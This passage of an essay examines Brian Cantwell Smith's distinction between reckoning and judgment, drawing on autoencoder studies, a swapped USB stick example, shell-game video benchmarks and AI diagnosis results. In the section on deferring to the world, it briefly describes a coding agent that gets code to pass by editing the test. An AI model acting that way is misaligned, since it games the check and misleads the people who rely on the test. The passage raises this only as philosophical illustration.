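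To look for such compounds, the team trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, allowing it only 2,304 entries of its own. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The 2,304 entries together accounted for 55.47% of the variance in the directions. In a test on 1,000 entries, a language model used descriptions of the parts to pick the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, much as a logger and a geneticist might count redwoods differently because they have different purposes.

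However, some of the splitting may come from the method. GPT-2 appears to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. If only one dictionary entry can be active at a time, covering the whole circle to within 10% takes 32 evenly spaced directions, and covering it to within 5% takes 63. If two entries can be active together, three directions are enough for an exact description. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a general version of this: splitting is unavoidable when the error has to be low and a feature has more dimensions than the number of entries allowed to be active. The number of entries then depends on the resolution, as with the islands, but they all describe one definite, continuous shape. A continuous shape fits Smith's picture better than a list of separate concepts would, but a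 better method might find the same shape every time.

Another defect makes the method's lists hard to read as a classification. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how a general entry can develop "blind spots" when more specialised entries take over some of its cases. For example, an entry for punctuation might stop responding to commas.

Even with a fixed dictionary size, the list of features can vary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders learn different features even when their training differs only in the random starting values. The islands analogy does not capture this variation, because two surveyors with the same instrument would draw the same map.

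In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues measured how closely such dictionaries agree. For each pair, they distributed each entry's activity in one dictionary over the entries in the other, favouring entries that are active on the same words. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two dictionaries each had an entry for words like "mom" and "dad". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first entry's activity went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second entry's activity, so the two entries matched only partly. In three larger models, the most active entries, with about half of the total activity, accounted for only 16–29% of the mismatch between dictionaries. The least active, with about a tenth of the activity, accounted for 28–40%. The dictionaries therefore agree best on the most active entries, which suggests that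 some features are more than accidents of training.

There is other evidence for concept-like features. Leask and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicts text when a dictionary's approximation replaces the real activations. On a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them unchanged, the smallest dictionary scored 91.5% and the largest 98.0%. A list of separate features, each present to some degree, therefore preserves most of the information GPT-2 uses to predict text. But the largest dictionary has 128 times as many entries as the smallest and removes only 58% of the squared error that the smallest leaves. It still misses a lot of detail, though most of that detail seems to matter little for predicting the next word.

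A sparse autoencoder produces a list of separate features whether or not the network is organised that way, so treating the list as a discovery about the network risks what Smith called an inscription error. The prediction scores reduce this risk because they depend on how the original model behaves with the approximation in place.

Language models learn from text written by people who have already divided the world into scientists, Germans and famous people. Mitchell writes that the models are "handed the world on a silver platter". GPT-2's feature for Einstein may therefore owe more to the people who wrote its training text than to any general tendency of networks to form concepts. A network trained on unlabelled video would be a better test of whether networks have that tendency.

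## What deep learning still lacks: taking an object as an object

GPT-2's feature for Albert Einstein becomes active when a text is about him. On Smith's account, a person who thinks about Einstein also takes him to be one particular man, whose life included more than any text records and whom texts could describe wrongly. Smith called this taking an object *as* an object, and argued in his 2019 book that no existing network does it.

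Smith set several conditions for taking an object as an object. A system has to distinguish an object from a description the object fits, and how things appear from how they are. When its representation doesn't match the world, it has to go by the world, which Smith called *deference*. It also has to care whether it is right and take itself to be a knower.

### The swapped USB stick

In an example quoted on drossbucket, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that was there when the user clicked, not that it was fooled, since anyone can be. The user may have wanted the file on Anna's stick, which is now in the trickster's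 pocket, but nothing in the computer represents a stick in a pocket.

Checking the stick's serial number would only partly solve this problem. Many USB sticks report a serial number, so the program can record it when the user clicks and check it again before writing. If Anna's stick is number 4711 and the trickster's is 9302, the program stops. But a trickster who copies Anna's number onto another stick still gets the file, because "the stick numbered 4711" is just another description. A secret key inside the chip would be harder to copy, but "the stick that holds this key" is also a description.

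This argument seems to work against people too. Anna knows her stick by its colour and a scratch on the case, and a good enough copy would fool her. Smith grants that at the moment of copying there may be "no detectable physical difference" for the computer, so he can't be asking for perfect detection. But Anna meant her own stick, so she has made a mistake in accepting the copy, and she will go looking for the original when the swap comes to light. The copy met the program's only condition, so by its own standard the program did nothing wrong.

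Smith therefore seems to want a system that treats a serial number as evidence of which stick this is. A program can partly do this if a programmer gives it a record for Anna's stick that does not depend on the slot, and has it estimate the probability that the stick in the slot is hers. Suppose someone swaps the stick 1% of the time, and one substitute in a thousand carries a copied number. If the number matches, the probability of a swap falls to about 1 in 100,000. If a camera then shows a hand changing the sticks, the program can raise that probability and list Anna's stick as missing.

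A defender of Smith would answer that the programmer decided in advance that there are sticks and that they still exist when they are in pockets, so crediting the program with that insight would be an inscription error. That may be right, but it changes the objection from whether a machine can make the distinction to where the distinction came from.

### Why contact is not enough

Smith used the example of the stick to argue against the 4E ("embodied, embedded, extended, enacted") movement, which tried to ground intelligence in the body. Some roboticists in this tradition thought embodiment made representation unnecessary, and Ross names Rodney Brooks as one of them. For example, a robot can follow a wall by reacting to its sensors, without a stored map of the wall.

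The computer in Smith's example has direct electrical contact with a stick both before and after the swap. That contact connects it to whatever is in the slot, but doesn't pick out Anna's stick. The wall-following robot has the same limitation, but it is harmless there because any wall will do. The limitation matters when the task concerns one particular thing, especially if that thing is out of reach. Ross's examples of things an agent can only represent include an object passing behind a barrier and the career of Napoleon.

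Smith thought that representation holds a system accountable to absent things partly "via a vast network of social practices". Name labels, receipts and other people's complaints help ensure that a stick remains Anna's when nobody is looking at it. None of this counts against giving AI a body. A robot could use its body to keep track of the stick by turning its camera to follow the trickster's hand, but it would also need some record of what it was tracking.

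### Deferring to the world

Training corrects a network's errors by comparing its output with a label rather than with the object in the photograph, so it is not a form of deference to the object. Suppose somebody has labelled a photograph of a cat-shaped cushion "cat", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. Training then raises that probability, which makes the network worse, because the low probability was right. A person who picked up the cushion would have changed the label instead.

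Systems that can act are a harder case for Smith. A coding agent runs a program, receives an error message and rewrites the code, so something outside the agent has corrected it. Whether this is deference depends on what the agent does when it could pass the test without serving the test's purpose. If it gets the code to pass by editing the test, it has only satisfied the test. Hauser's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, has an older example of the same failure. A first-wave medical program might suggest treating a kidney infection by putting the kidney in boiling water, which would cure the infection but kill the patient.

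Hauser also points out that AI systems now create parts of the social world they are supposed to defer to, such as credit scores. If a low score leads every bank to refuse an applicant, the applicant never gets a loan to repay, so there is no repayment record that could show the score was wrong. Smith could reply that the score is still about something, namely whether the applicant would repay, but someone would have to lend the applicant money to find out.

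### Caring, and having something at stake

Smith thought a system must not only be able to tell right from wrong but also care about the difference. It "must matter, to it", he wrote in a passage quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, and he borrowed Haugeland's phrase that computers don't "give a damn". He may have required this partly because every representation leaves things out, so it always differs from the world in countless ways. A system that cares about the outcome has a reason to pursue the mismatches that matter, including those that nobody told it to check.

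Schrier takes Smith to mean that AI may lack a body to suffer the consequences more than it lacks intelligence. An animal that mistakes a predator for a bush is in trouble. Schrier imagines a system that classifies pixels as "cat", and then one that refuses to because the label would put the animal on the dinner menu. A system would go further still if it refused while knowing, and caring, that this might offend the host or leave the host hungry.

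Personal risk is easy to add to a machine, though. An engineer could make a robot lose battery charge with every wrong classification until it stops working. If that counts as caring, the gap is almost closed. If it doesn't, AI lacks something other than, or in addition to, a vulnerable body. Courts also look for judges with no personal stake, and Smith called judgment dispassionate. He asked for commitment both to one's own existence and to "the integrity of the world as world". Schrier's reading fits the first commitment better than the second.

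To distinguish appearance from reality, a system has to take itself to be a knower. Someone who thinks "this looks like Anna's stick, but it may not be" has to recognise that the look is part of their own view, which could be mistaken. A description of oneself can hardly be enough, since Smith's own 3-LISP gave programs a description of their own operations. Mitchell applies the point to chatbots, which can talk about their beliefs and desires. In her opinion they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. Hinton, who thinks chatbots understand what they are saying, would presumably disagree.

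### Borrowed categories

Smith's other criticism is that a network's categories belong to the people who made it. Ross contrasts his face recogniser, which has the concept of a face wired in, with one that builds its own concept from patterns of colour, contrast and shadow. Both may pick out the same photographs, so accuracy doesn't show which kind a recogniser is. If a network trained on unlabelled video learned to predict that the parts of a face move together, that would be better evidence that it had built its own concept.

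Smith wrote the book before language models became prominent, but Mitchell finds his point "excruciatingly true" of them because they learn from human text. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that the AI and consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere went further at a university event in Smith's honour in February 2026, saying that language models bear out Smith's critique rather than escape it.

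Smith's view of language models is known mainly through paraphrase. According to the University of Toronto's obituary, he acknowledged their startling results but maintained that judgment comes from a relationship to the world that machines do not have. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, is blunter. In an endorsement of Smith's last book published by Penguin Random House, he writes that generative AI produces "coherent hallucinations from tokens".

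Children inherit most of their categories too, but unlike a model trained only on text, they can check a word against the thing, as when a child notices that the "dog" in the garden is a fox. Models that process video have at least some opportunity to do this. We can't tell from where these models got their categories whether they can now keep track of an individual thing, but researchers have tested that directly.

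### Following one cup among three

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested models that take in video and answer in text. In their computer-generated videos, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, the cups change places five times in ten seconds, and the model has to say where the ball is. Half of the videos use face-down cards instead of cups. No single frame contains the answer. In March 2026, all the models they tested did about as well as guessing (33%).

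One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 80% on an older set of cup-game videos. Liu and Lee found that many of those videos had transparent cups or cups that looked different, so a model could pick the right cup without following it. On the 65 videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%. A distinctive cup can be identified by its description, like a stick with a serial number, and the model had apparently been matching descriptions, as Smith would have expected.

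Identical cups are harder because the order of the swaps matters. Suppose the ball starts on the left. If the left and middle cups swap, then the middle and right, then the left and right, the ball ends up on the left. If the first two swaps are reversed, it ends up in the middle. A model therefore has to carry the result of each swap into the next.

One solution is to give that job to another program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, had a model identify the object when the evidence was visible and left a separate video tracker to follow it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, instead changed the model itself. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and made its attention layers, which draw on information from earlier in the video, use their own earlier outputs:

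zₜ = f(xₜ, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is a layer's input for one short stretch of video and zₜ is its output. What the layer computes for one stretch is then available for the next, however long the video lasts. During training, the model had to output the ball's position after every stretch. For comparison, the team trained an unmodified Qwen on the same data with the same requirement, for twice as many steps. The team used cup games like Liu and Lee's and shell games that show each swap as an image. Training games had at most 8 swaps for cups or cards and at most 30 for shells.

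| Accuracy (%) | Cups, 5 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning in text | 96 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning in text | 84 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen, trained without the change | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| Qwen, trained with the change | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

The modified model was still right 84% of the time after 100 swaps. Ye and colleagues could also read the ball's position from the output of the model's fourth attention layer throughout such games. To test whether the model used this information, they copied it from one game into a second game halfway through, and 98% of the later answers switched to those for the first. The model therefore uses the position it tracks, so the tracking is more than an observer's interpretation.

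These results count against any claim that networks can only match descriptions. The modified model follows a hidden thing that looks exactly like its neighbours, over more swaps than it saw in training. However, it did no better than guessing unless it was told the ball's position at every stage of training, so people had specified what to keep track of. The ball was also always under one of the three cups, whereas a street trickster may slip it into a pocket, and the test allowed only three answers. The test therefore does not show what the model would do if someone lifted the cup and nothing was there, which is the situation that would call for deference.

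The change also lowered the model's score on questions about the order of events by 7.7 points in a general test of video understanding. Working out when somebody swapped a stick depends on remembering that order.

### When AI diagnoses better than physicians

Diagnosis is a standard example of work that needs judgment. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step and was the subject of a study published in *Science* in October. Its several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American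 emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Specialists or teams would normally handle a hospital's hardest cases, so the comparison somewhat favors the machine. But the emergency result is harder to explain away, and it has a precedent. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported in May that an OpenAI model got 67% of emergency diagnoses right or nearly right, compared with 55% for physicians.

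Smith could still call this reckoning. Somebody has already put each case into medical terms, and there is a correct answer to find. A simulated patient consists entirely of a description, so the study cannot test whether the system distinguishes a patient from a record that describes one. But if that makes the task reckoning for the machine, it is also reckoning for the physicians, and much of what people call clinical judgment is reckoning that machines do better. Smith might have accepted this. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where judgment is needed, and that, impressed by machines, they would come to expect only reckoning from one another.

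Smith's claim then risks becoming untestable. He defined reckoning by what a system fails to understand, so a defender can reclassify any success as reckoning after the fact. Hauser thinks Smith does show how to determine whether a system is capable of judgment, but Keer's post on drossbucket suggests otherwise. She finds the idea of keeping track of things beyond immediate contact fairly specific, but is much less sure what taking an object as an object would involve. Smith's idea of judgment also includes wisdom and "even virtue", and a machine or a person could pass every version of the USB test without having virtue. In a comment on Keer's post, the writer David Chapman guesses that Smith's main point is that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean. On that reading, Smith has identified a gap but has not described a mechanism that an engineer could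 build or a critic could show to be unnecessary.

Some of his conditions have testable consequences. Suppose a nurse accidentally swaps two patients' blood samples, and a patient who is sitting up and talking gets a result showing a potassium level that would normally be fatal. A system that only fits diagnoses to records will look for a disease that explains the result. A system that defers to the patient over the record will request another sample and, ideally, ask whose blood the first one was. If AI systems reliably handled many such mix-ups that their designers had not anticipated, it would be hard to maintain that they cannot tell a patient from a description. That would not settle whether they cared about the patient, and Smith gave no comparable test for caring. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where a record may not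 match the person it is supposed to describe.
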